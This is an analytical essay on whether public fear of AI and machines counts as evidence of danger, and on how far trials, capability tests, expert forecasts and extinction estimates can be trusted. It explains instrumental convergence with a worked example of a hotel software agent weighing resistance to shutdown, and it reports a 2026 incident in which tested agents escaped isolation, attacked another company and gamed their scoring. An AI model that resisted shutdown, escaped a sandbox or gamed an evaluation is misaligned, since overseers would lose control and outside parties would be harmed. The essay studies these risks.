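Most people put up with a smoke alarm that goes off when they burn the toast, because an alarm that never did so might also sleep through a fire. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, argues that evolution has set the body's defences, including anxiety, on the same basis. Fleeing costs the same whether or not there is a lion (call this cost CR). Staying put costs nothing if there is no lion and a great deal if there is one (CD). If pD is the probability of a lion, the average cost of staying is pD × CD, so the animal should flee whenever

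pD > CR/CD.

Nesse supposes that an animal uses 100 calories to run away and loses the equivalent of 10,000 in a lion attack. The animal should then flee from any noise with more than a 1% chance of coming from a lion. This 1% is its action threshold, the probability of harm above which a protective measure is worth taking.

Nesse adds that 99% of the responses will be false alarms, but that is true only for noises exactly at the threshold. The animal also runs from a roar a few metres away, which is seldom a false alarm. In his earlier paper, Nesse limited the figure to responses at the threshold and calculated that false alarms would make up between 37% and 89% of all responses, depending on how common the danger is, how well the animal can recognise it and how much harm a miss does. The principle therefore doesn't justify dismissing 99% of fears, or excusing a fear that is wrong 99% of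 the time.

The rule also assumes that running away gives complete protection. If running only halves the expected loss, it saves 5,000 calories and the threshold rises to 2%. If the lion is so fast that running saves only 50 calories on average, the animal should not burn 100 calories running even if the lion is certainly there. Similarly, a large danger does not justify a safety measure that barely reduces it.

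Besides false alarms, people can fail to feel fear when the danger is real. Marks and Nesse (1994) raised the possibility of a disorder of too little anxiety, because anxiety normally protects people. Healthy people can also have too little anxiety, as the hotel employees did with their software agent.

### When the response costs billions

A guest who steps back from the lobby robot loses a second or two. If the same fear led a government to ban such robots, the ban could cost billions, but the guest's nervous system doesn't account for that. Under the principle, the threshold should change with the cost. A $10 billion measure that would completely prevent a $100 billion loss is worth taking only if the probability of the loss is above 10%, ten times the threshold for the lion. If the loss would be $10 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.1%. The trigger for running away may therefore be too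 sensitive for public policy or not sensitive enough.

A precaution that seems minor on any one day can also add up to a large loss over decades. Nesse mentions the ban on parking beside fire hydrants in many American communities, which takes away those spaces every day, although the chance that a fire engine will need a particular hydrant on a given day is less than 1 in 100,000. He had no data, but he suspects that communities would be safer if they put parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department.

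Even a reliable alarm sometimes shouldn't affect a decision. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) analyses software that warns of break-ins to a computer network, assuming that ignoring a real break-in costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. For one detector, an alarm should affect the operator's response only if between about 1 in 15 million and 0.71% of attempts to use the system are break-ins. The operator should ignore every alarm if the rate is lower, and treat every attempt as a break-in, with or without an alarm, if it is higher.

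The limits are much closer together for the invented fear with a likelihood ratio of 2. If a measure is worth taking above a 10% probability of harm, this fear can change the decision only when the prior is between about 5% and 38%. Outside that range, the probability stays on the same side of 10% whether people are frightened or calm.

An alarm's threshold can also shift with experience. Animals that repeatedly meet a cue without harm usually respond to it less, much as a taxi passenger relaxes after twenty minutes. But Nesse notes that people who have a panic attack often react as if they had met a real danger, and become more prone to further attacks. If people grow more afraid of a machine after a series of frights in which nobody got hurt, the frights may have caused the increase without any change in the machine.

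### The same idea applied to beliefs

A person can run from a noise without believing that a lion is there. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, argue that evolution has also biased what people believe. Moving a threshold to get fewer false alarms produces more misses, and vice versa. If one of these errors was regularly more harmful over evolutionary history, selection should have favoured minds that lean towards the other, even if they make more mistakes overall.

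Haselton and Buss tested the theory on beliefs about courtship. They predicted that women would underestimate men's willingness to commit, because an ancestral woman who trusted the wrong man might have had to raise a child alone. In a study of 217 undergraduates, women rated men's tendency to avoid commitment at 4.52 out of 7, while men rated it at 3.96. This fits the prediction, but the study had no independent measure of men's commitment, so the men may have been wrong instead. *The Paranoid Optimist*, by Haselton and Nettle, extends the theory to many other judgements, including when an approaching object will arrive.

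If fear of machines biases beliefs in this way, a government could easily count the size of a harm twice. Suppose the real probability of an accident is 2%, but frightened people put it at 10% because the accident would be terrible. Suppose also that a preventive measure is worth taking if the probability is above 5%, a threshold already set low because the accident would be terrible. A government that compares the public's 10% with this threshold will act, although the real probability doesn't justify it. Governments should allow for caution when they set the threshold, and make their estimate of the probability as accurate as possible.

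### Who has had a chance to learn

Whether someone can tell dangerous machines from safe ones by feeling depends on how they acquired that feeling. According to Kahneman and Klein, skilled intuition requires reliable signs and an adequate chance to learn them, which takes long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. The signs can be reliable without being certain. Poker has reliable signs because good bets reliably improve a player's chances, even though many of them lose. Stock picking lacks them because share prices already reflect any useful public information.

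Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had a feeling about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by touching their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions came true because he was infecting them.

A layperson facing a humanoid robot meets neither condition. They have probably seen few such robots and have never learned which ones went on to hurt somebody. If they walk away, they don't find out whether they were right to. But most pedestrians have spent years judging whether an approaching car will stop, and they find out within seconds whether they were right. Their alarm at a driverless taxi that isn't slowing down therefore deserves more weight than their alarm at its empty driver's seat. Some of what they have learned, such as looking for the driver's eyes,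 will no longer help.

A safety engineer who has worked with factory robots for twenty years is better placed. Worn brakes and badly placed sensors produce recognisable signs, and faults and near misses provide regular feedback. The engineer's unease about a new robot arm could therefore be skilled intuition, even if they cannot yet explain it. Their unease would be less reliable for a rare kind of accident they had never seen. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Other fires had given them no opportunity to learn the signs. Engineers typically refuse to judge matters outside their competence, which helps in such cases.

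The AI researcher is the hardest case. Someone who trains models every week soon finds out whether a hunch about a training run was right, and may become very good at such hunches. But the researcher has had no practice at predicting whether an unprecedented system will cause a catastrophe, and may get no feedback until it is too late. Any confidence about that prediction may well come from experience with training runs. Kahneman and Klein observe that professionals often become overconfident when they apply knowledge from tasks they have mastered to tasks they have not, and that experienced analysts have done no better than newspaper readers at long-range political forecasts.

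Even so, the researcher may notice something a layperson would miss. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise an anomalous situation as a sign of genuine expertise. A researcher who feels that a system is behaving unlike any earlier one could be right about that without knowing how likely it is to do harm. Klein's "premortem" is one way to turn such a feeling into something other people can check. Team members imagine that their project has ended in disaster, and each takes two minutes to write down the reasons. Engineers can then test the system for the faults they listed.

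## Whether the origin of the fear discredits it

A guest who learns that a slightly misplaced eye caused their fear of the lobby robot may well trust the fear less afterwards. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. It undermines a belief by showing that what caused it has no connection with its truth. Against gut fear of machines, the argument has three premises:

1. The fear comes from mental habits that humans formed for other purposes, such as dealing with hostile strangers.
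2. Those habits would produce the fear whether or not machines were dangerous.
3. A belief that arises in this way is no evidence of its own truth.

If all three are right, a government should give the fear no weight when it estimates how dangerous a machine is. The argument depends mostly on the claim that people would be afraid whether or not a machine is dangerous, which means the fear has a likelihood ratio of 1. If people feared dangerous machines even slightly more often than safe ones, the fear would be weak evidence of danger.

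### Rivals, ghosts and golems

In *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), Pinker argues that people confuse intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, with having a particular goal. He thinks they reason roughly that because humans are cleverer than other animals and have domesticated or exterminated many of them, a machine cleverer than humans would do the same to us. He compares this to worrying that jet planes, which already fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. He thinks humans have a drive to dominate rivals as well as intelligence because they evolved through natural selection, which is a competition, and that a machine somebody designed could be intelligent without having that drive.

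In the 2017 Quillette essay, a psychologist finds the same habit in what people believe about aliens and ghosts. People imagine that aliens would cross interstellar space to plunder the Earth, and that death turns an ordinary person into a remorseless stalker. The psychologist thinks both beliefs come from an evolved distrust of outsiders with unknown purposes. If ghosts do not exist, people's fear of them shows that this distrust can arise without any danger, but it doesn't show that people are as likely to fear a safe machine as a dangerous one.

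In the Los Angeles Times article *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (2020), the psychologist Iris Berent traces the fear to a different habit of thought. We expect objects to move only when something touches them, and people to move because of what they know and want. A ball that started rolling by itself would astonish us, but a person walking to the fridge would not. Berent adds that, deep down, people think of the mind as separate from matter, even if they know that thinking happens in the brain. Psychologists call this intuitive dualism.

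A robot vacuum cleaner violates this expectation because it is made of plastic and silicon but acts on information. According to Berent, people would rather credit such a machine with an immaterial mind and a will of its own than accept that matter can think. The clash frightens them, and they mistake their fear for a threat from the machine. She points out that this fear is much older than computers. In Jewish legend, the golem, a river-clay figure, came to life and rebelled.

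The golem is good evidence that people can imagine a rebellion without a real machine to prompt it. But Berent's explanation seems to imply that people would be uneasy about robot vacuum cleaners, and few owners seem to fear that theirs will rebel. It also fits poorly with Gray and Wegner's experiment, in which a computer that could plan and act independently hardly disturbed anyone.

Berent concedes that none of this proves a robot rebellion impossible. She wants governments to regulate AI aggressively because it threatens privacy, security, democracy and the economy. She objects to fear of a rebellion because it distracts people from these dangers.

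Both psychologists were nevertheless confident that no takeover was in sight. Their theories about the mind can't justify that confidence, so it must have come from their view of the technology, which now looks dated. Pinker knew of no project to build general AI, and noted that no program had made a move towards taking over the lab. Berent pointed out that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, listed McDonald's restaurants when asked for restaurants other than McDonald's. Several companies now openly pursue general AI, and in 2026 AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers during tests.

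### Old habits and real features

Lim, Yong and Tan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Motives, and Evolutionary Mismatch*, give some support to the premise that the fear is an old habit. They suggest that people may mistake a machine that imitates human speech and emotion for a person from outside their group, and become defensive. In one experiment they review, people used blasts of noise to show more hostility to robots on the opposing team than to humans on it. But other studies found that people competed less with robots on their own team than with humans on the other, so the robot's team evidently mattered too.

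People also learn to fear machines from experience. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson argues that most people were vaguely optimistic about the future until ChatGPT and similar systems gave them a glimpse of it. He thinks the fear is mostly misplaced, but on his account people were reacting to something they had seen a real machine do. Others have read about a crash or an AI-assisted fraud. It is unclear how much of the fear comes from such reports. Fear learned this way can be no more accurate than the news, and newspapers report a driverless taxi that hits a cyclist but not the thousands of trips without incident.

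Even if the fear comes from an old habit, the habit may work well enough for a new purpose. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* makes a similar point about moral beliefs by comparing them with mathematics. Evolution presumably did not select our ancestors for algebra, but an explanation of a competent mathematician's beliefs would be misleading if it left out their grasp of the mathematics. Hopster (2018) argues in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* that the success of debunking arguments about morality depends on the details of how people came to hold their beliefs. Debunking the fear of machines therefore requires showing that the old habit fails when people apply it to machines.

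The origin of a fear clearly discredits it in some cases, because a machine's appearance can change how people feel about it without changing how safe it is. A marketer writing for the website Edge described an early driverless car that looked like a puppy, with wide eyes and a button nose. He admired the design because it made the car impossible to hate, and admitted that he would find it hard to attack the car with an axe even if it were deadlier than an assault rifle.

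But people also respond to features that do affect the danger. Złotowski and colleagues found that people felt more threatened by robots they believed could disregard commands. Such robots would be harder to stop if something went wrong. Opacity, the difficulty of seeing what a system is doing and why, is another such feature. Lim and colleagues expect people to be especially suspicious of AI when they are unsure of its "intentions." In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson gives an economic reason why this suspicion could be sensible. When owners can't see exactly what their managers are doing, the managers can serve themselves at the owners' expense, and he expects the same of AI systems whose work people can't easily track.

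Gut fear is therefore probably almost no evidence of danger when it responds to a machine's face (a likelihood ratio of about 1), and weak evidence when it responds to real autonomy or opacity (somewhat above 1). Nobody can calculate the second ratio from these experiments, because they varied people's beliefs about robots rather than comparing dangerous robots with safe ones.

### What a debunked belief leaves behind

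Even if the debunking argument succeeds completely, discarding the fear leaves the probability of danger at whatever level the other evidence supports. In the same way, learning that a clock showing three has stopped removes a reason to think it is three without giving any reason to think it isn't.

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by its origin instead of by the reasons for and against it. Arguing that AI is safe because someone's fear of it came from watching *The Terminator* commits this fallacy. But if the film really is the only cause of the fear, it is valid to conclude that the fear is not evidence about AI either way. Pinker and Berent can legitimately use psychology to discount the fear, but they need evidence about machines to show that there is little to fear.

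Debunking arguments also tend to discredit more than their users intend. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) argues that using evolution to undermine only particular beliefs about what is good or right conflicts with a broader argument that would undermine all such beliefs. He also argues that if debunking arguments work at all, they force us to revise our values radically. Beliefs about the dangers of machines are easier to defend because we can check many of them against injuries, thefts and test results. But Kahane's warning still applies to anyone who looks for the evolutionary origins of other people's fear without doing the same for their own calm.

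### A danger without malice

One argument that AI could be dangerous doesn't rely on fear or a hostile machine. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name instrumental convergence. They argued that capable systems with very different final goals would have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, keeps that goal unchanged, improves its abilities and acquires money, computing power or other resources.

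Suppose, with invented figures, that the hotel's software agent has the goal of paying as many bills on time as possible. It predicts that 95% will be paid on time if it keeps running, but only 70% if the manager switches it off and goes back to paying by hand. An agent that chooses only by this figure has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though it has no fear of death or hostility toward the manager. The same would be true if its goal were to waste as few towels as possible, provided it predicted that the staff would waste more.

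Pinker's distinction between intelligence and goals doesn't refute this argument, because Bostrom also separates the two, holding that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. The conflict with people would be over shared resources and the off switch, which an agent could care about without any drive to dominate.

A common objection is that a machine would have a drive for self-preservation only if somebody programmed it in. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists this among many objections to worrying about AI. The 2017 Quillette essay similarly describes aggression as a complex adaptation that takes thousands or millions of years to develop. This is a good reason not to expect machines to be aggressive in the way humans are, but a weaker reason not to expect them to protect themselves as part of a plan. A chess program, for example, needs no instinct to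 guard its queen, because losing the queen makes it harder to win.

Another objection is that an agent with a reason to resist shutdown may still not resist. Suppose the agent has an even chance of blocking the manager. If it succeeds, the hotel will pay 95% of its bills on time, but if it fails, the manager will wipe the system and the hotel will pay only 40% on time. Resisting then gives an average of 67.5%, compared with 70% from accepting the shutdown, so the agent accepts. The hotel could also give it a limited task that ends on Friday, or make obeying a shutdown part of its goal. But if the agent became capable enough to block the manager nine times in ten, resisting would give an average of 89.5%. Good behaviour by a weak system may therefore be a poor guide to how a stronger one would behave.

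Pinker also ridicules the best-known illustration of the danger, in which an AI with the goal of making paper clips turns everything within reach into paper clips, including people. He argues that the story is self-refuting, because its humans are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and the machine can rearrange matter but can't work out what its makers meant. Pinker considers understanding a speaker's intent part of intelligence. This is a fair point against a machine that misunderstands its orders, but a machine could understand what people want without aiming to provide it, as a con artist usually does with a victim.

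Testing is a stronger defence, and Hanson relies on it too. He expects many organisations to supply competing AI systems and to test them closely, because the suppliers are liable for any harm the systems cause. He grants that the systems might deceive people when they could get away with it, but says that humans do the same, and that fear of punishment and retaliation usually keeps them from starting revolutions. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that Hanson too readily assumes these incentives would still work if AI systems held most of the hard power.

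A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that AI systems need not be on the same side. Clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else, but they don't see themselves as a group with common interests. An AI plotting against humans would have to tell other AIs, and any of them might expose the plan. Another reader replied that this assumes many AIs would reliably side with people, which is the point in dispute.

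Instrumental convergence shows that a machine could do serious harm without hating anyone, so the danger could be real even if every frightening film about robots is wrong about their psychology. It doesn't show that a takeover is likely. How far the idea applies to real systems depends on whether they pursue goals consistently enough to plan around a shutdown, which researchers can test.

### When calm is the mistake

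The debunking argument can also discredit a lack of fear. The marketer writing for Edge argued that, for most of our evolution, the avoidable threats people noticed were about our own size and wanted to hurt us, such as wild animals and other people. We are worse at noticing threats without a face. Companies have spent billions of dollars on advertising to make people worry about bacteria, but nobody needs a campaign against approaching an escaped tiger. If he is right, people could stay calm about a dangerous software agent simply because it doesn't resemble the threats we evolved to notice.

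Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He thinks gut feelings respond poorly to anything abstract. He pictured burning cities when he thought about nuclear war, but little more than tiny robots when he thought about an AI catastrophe. For years he took his lack of visceral worry as a sign that the arguments might be wrong. He now gives it less weight, partly because people can fail to feel the reality even of things that are certain. Everyone knows that they will die, yet many people take it in only when a doctor shows them the scans.

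Carlsmith turns this into a test of whether someone's beliefs are consistent. In one example, a person is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model, will be "scary smart", and would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But while the danger still feels remote, they may say 10%. They will then become much more worried when the model arrives, even though they expected it to be scary smart.

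Consistency limits how much more worried a person can expect to become. Suppose someone now puts the probability of catastrophe at *c* and sees a chance *q* that they will later put it at *x* times *c* or higher. Their current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so *c* must be at least *q* × *x* × *c*, and *q* can't exceed 1/*x*. Someone who puts the probability at 1% should therefore see at most a 10% chance of ever putting it at 10% or higher.

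Carlsmith thinks he failed this test himself. In a 2021 report he gave a 5% probability of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% probability that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. These imply a risk of about 8% if such AI is built. When he imagined facing a machine that could outdo humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more scared than he would be of an 8% risk. Soon after the report, he more than doubled his estimate.

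A rise in worry can be predictable without being a mistake. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which people in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them. Their risk of death is 8%. They expect to pass a sign after a mile if there is no waterfall. There is therefore an 80% chance that they will see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%. They can predict this small increase, but a jump to 50% would need some other explanation.

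The arithmetic can show that someone's calm now is inconsistent with their fear later, but not which of the two is wrong. Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a flying phobia who knows they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane. They shouldn't raise their estimate in advance, because the later fear will be the mistake. He tends to trust his future self about AI because it will have more information, but he calls this a judgement call. He also notes that people sometimes react surprisingly little when an AI ability they once feared arrives, which could be a reason to worry less now.

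Much of the evidence for the reverse argument is introspection and well-chosen examples. Hanson gives nuclear energy as a counterexample, saying that fifty years ago the public thought they saw a nuclear future unusually vividly and basically voted against it. Radiation has no face either, so people evidently can fear a faceless technology once they picture it vividly.

### Fear of strange descendants

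Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI is fear of a future that belongs to someone else. He argues that human values vary greatly between cultures, that cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace may increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Even without AI, our human descendants would then soon have more power than we have and very different values. He argues that people are much more afraid of descendants made of "metal and math" because prejudice and fear of change lead them to treat AI systems as outsiders.

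This explanation doesn't fit everyone. One reader told Hanson that he and many of his friends welcome new technology in general but think superhuman AI could end the human race. Carlsmith also objects that some differences are good reasons for fear, such as a neighbour's willingness to murder. He thinks Hanson is too quick to conclude that AI systems will have values like ours because they will learn to fit into a human economy. And if our human descendants would have values that horrified us even after careful reflection, we would have reason to worry about them too, but no less reason to worry about AI.

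If Hanson is partly right, though, the debunking argument doesn't address part of what people feel. Someone who doesn't want machines to inherit the world may be right about how likely an accident is. They object to an outcome that Hanson himself considers plausible, in which AI systems gradually own more and humans are no longer at the centre of civilisation. An expert can tell them how likely this is but can't show that they ought to welcome it. A government would have to debate their objection as a statement of what they will accept.

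### Applying both arguments evenly

If people's fear of a machine is no evidence that it is dangerous, their calm is no evidence that it is safe. For example, if people fear 60% of dangerous machines and 60% of safe ones, they stay calm about 40% of each, so neither reaction helps distinguish the two. A minister who dismisses the public's fear of humanoid robots for this reason cannot then treat the public's calm about software agents as reassuring.

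The same goes for arguments about why experts believe what they do. Yampolskiy suggests that AI researchers underestimate the danger because they are optimistic, their income depends on AI, and a machine that outperformed them would threaten their self-worth. These may be good reasons to discount a researcher's reassurance, but they don't show that AI is dangerous. Numerical estimates can be biased too. Carlsmith's 5% came from a detailed report, yet he still thinks a lack of visceral worry had held it down. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that people consistently give overconfident estimates about abstract, distant things, which is a reason to doubt confident alarm as well as confident reassurance.

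Some feelings have a little value as evidence. Alarm at a machine that ignores commands deserves more weight than alarm at how a machine's face looks, and the calm of people who have used a machine for years deserves more weight than the calm of people who have never thought about it. Otherwise, estimates of the probability of danger should depend on arguments and observations that people can check regardless of how they feel.

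## What experts know about AI risk and how reliable their judgements are

Some expert evidence about AI comes from experiments that anyone with enough time and money could repeat, and some is closer to a guess. A government that gives all of it equal weight because experts produced it will sometimes rely on guesses.

### Five kinds of evidence

The table starts with the evidence that other people can check most directly.

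| Kind of evidence | What it can show | How others can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trial | Whether access to AI changes what people manage to do | Repeat the trial or reanalyse its data |
| Capability test | What a system can do on set tasks | Run the same tasks again |
| Incident investigation | What went wrong on one occasion | Read the logs, if the company shares them |
| Structured forecast | How likely a defined event is by a given date | Wait, then score the forecast |
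| Personal probability of catastrophe | How likely one expert thinks disaster is | Examine the reasons, since nobody can score the number in time |

A capability test is often easier to repeat than a trial, but it requires more guesswork. Someone still has to judge how much a model with a high score on a virology exam would help a person with no laboratory experience.

The great strength of incident investigations is that they examine real events. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The researchers running the test did not know, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Roughly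 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to outwit it (SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises the findings). Anyone with the logs can check the number of messages, but the agents' reasons are a matter of interpretation, and a single incident can't show how often such things happen.

Experts who disagree about the risk of extinction can agree about this kind of evidence. The attack is a clear example of the danger Bengio and colleagues saw in the autonomy of AI agents.

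The evidence on AI risk that is easiest to check tends to concern the smallest questions, such as whether a chatbot helped some students grow cells one summer. Researchers can't run a similar trial to find out whether AI will end civilisation.

### A trial with 153 beginners

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, do very well on written biology tests, and many experts worry that they could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models help beginners in a real laboratory.

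In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, four in five of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks at a site in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

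The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Staff told the participants what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from a list that included useless ones. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

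Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce this difference. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

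Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people using AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped.

The trial shows fairly clearly that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virus-makers within eight weeks. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the people with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the central tasks. A 27% completion rate would have meant about 21 people with AI finishing, but four did.

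The trial cannot rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. Because so few people in either group finished, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also does not show what someone with more training could do with the same models. On the other hand, a real attacker would have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps together, all of which the trial left out.

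The models tested are also out of date. Participants got access to GPT-5 only on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, and companies have released much stronger systems since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that a leading model could do. A government that cited the 5.2% in late 2026 as proof that AI poses no biological danger would be relying on a test of models that its citizens had mostly stopped using.

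### How to score a forecast

Where no trial is possible, researchers can ask experts for predictions. This is called elicitation, and to get a usable prediction, it starts with a question precise enough for somebody to settle later, such as "What will be the highest score on this exam by 31 December?" rather than "Will AI be dangerous?" Organisers often ask for a range as well as a best guess, for instance the score that the expert thinks has a 25% chance of being too high. They usually report the median answer, so that a single extreme answer makes little difference.

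Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If someone well calibrated gives a 10% chance to each of 100 events, about ten should occur. But a well-calibrated forecaster can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, anyone can be perfectly calibrated by forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day.

The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling wet days from dry ones. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. If the real chance is 10%, that forecast averages 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. A forecast of 1% would average 0.098 and one of 30% would average 0.13, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 10% can expect the best score by saying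 10%.

Superforecasters are people who have made accurate forecasts across many questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) uses the label for people who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on a public forecasting site. Their skill lasted from year to year, but they demonstrated it on geopolitical questions.

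### Too slow about tests, too alarmed about the laboratory

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a panel of AI scientists, industry staff, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters that the institute surveys with new questions every month. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. An earlier study by the institute found the same mistake among specialists and superforecasters on three other tests.

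One reader pointed out that the programming set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, whereas the four previous leaders had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. Five problems are weak evidence for judging experts, but another forecast also looks too low.

METR measures the longest software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete at a chosen success rate. When the panel answered questions in April and May 2026, the record at the 80% level was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

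Experts have underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but they overestimated how much it would help people do laboratory work. The specialists and forecasters who made predictions for the biology trial expected far more beginners to succeed with AI than actually did. Past underestimates therefore don't justify assuming more danger than experts predict in every case, because raising every forecast would have made the biology forecast worse.

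The panel's longer-term forecasts have not been scored yet. The median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all the useful work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

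Strictly speaking, the panel predicted when most of its members would agree that such a system exists. This wording means the question can be answered without an agreed test for AGI, but it also makes the result easy to misreport. An earlier finding had read like a plain probability of rapid progress. After criticism, the institute reworded it to make clear that experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose a "rapid progress" scenario, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

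### Numbers for the end of humanity

In 2022 the same institute ran a tournament on threats to human survival, in which specialists and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Few participants changed their minds, according to the tournament's report, even though they could win money by persuading others. The median AI specialist put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. A quarter of the specialists said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) called the tournament the best exercise of its kind and used its results to argue that nobody should base policy on such numbers.

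Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish AI research. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, says the median respondent put the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 10%. A year earlier the median had been 5%. The mean was higher, at about 18%, because some respondents gave very high figures. 26% of respondents put the probability at 25% or more.

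| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or a similarly severe, permanent loss of power | 5% |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or a similarly severe, permanent loss of power | 10% |

The rows of the table do not all measure the same thing, because someone who expects machines to sideline people without killing them would give a higher answer to the survey than to the tournament. The survey's 10% response rate also makes it risky to generalize to all AI researchers. The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. Everyone answered before the attack on Hugging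 Face.

### Are such numbers any use to a government?

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. Human extinction by AI has no past cases, and they don't think the extinction of other animals or the industrial revolution is similar enough to help. The second is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects them with large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI companies and governments will behave. That leaves the third, the forecaster's own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers."

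A good track record justifies trusting forecasters' judgement in geopolitics, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record on ordinary events can hide enormous errors about rare ones. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good, except that they never give a probability below 1%. The second would put a one-in-a-million danger at 1%, exaggerating it ten-thousandfold. By their calculation, it would take about a trillion forecasts for Brier scores, a standard measure of accuracy, to show reliably which forecaster was better.

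The figure of a trillion is so high partly because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, which makes the comparison depend more on luck. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. That is still far more than any human forecaster will answer, so the conclusion still holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a legitimate government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, and that a risk estimate its own author can't explain doesn't provide one. They accept forecasts of nearer, better-defined outcomes, such as test results and effects on jobs. On extinction, they want policies that would do some good whether the risk is large or negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they believe would probably increase the danger.

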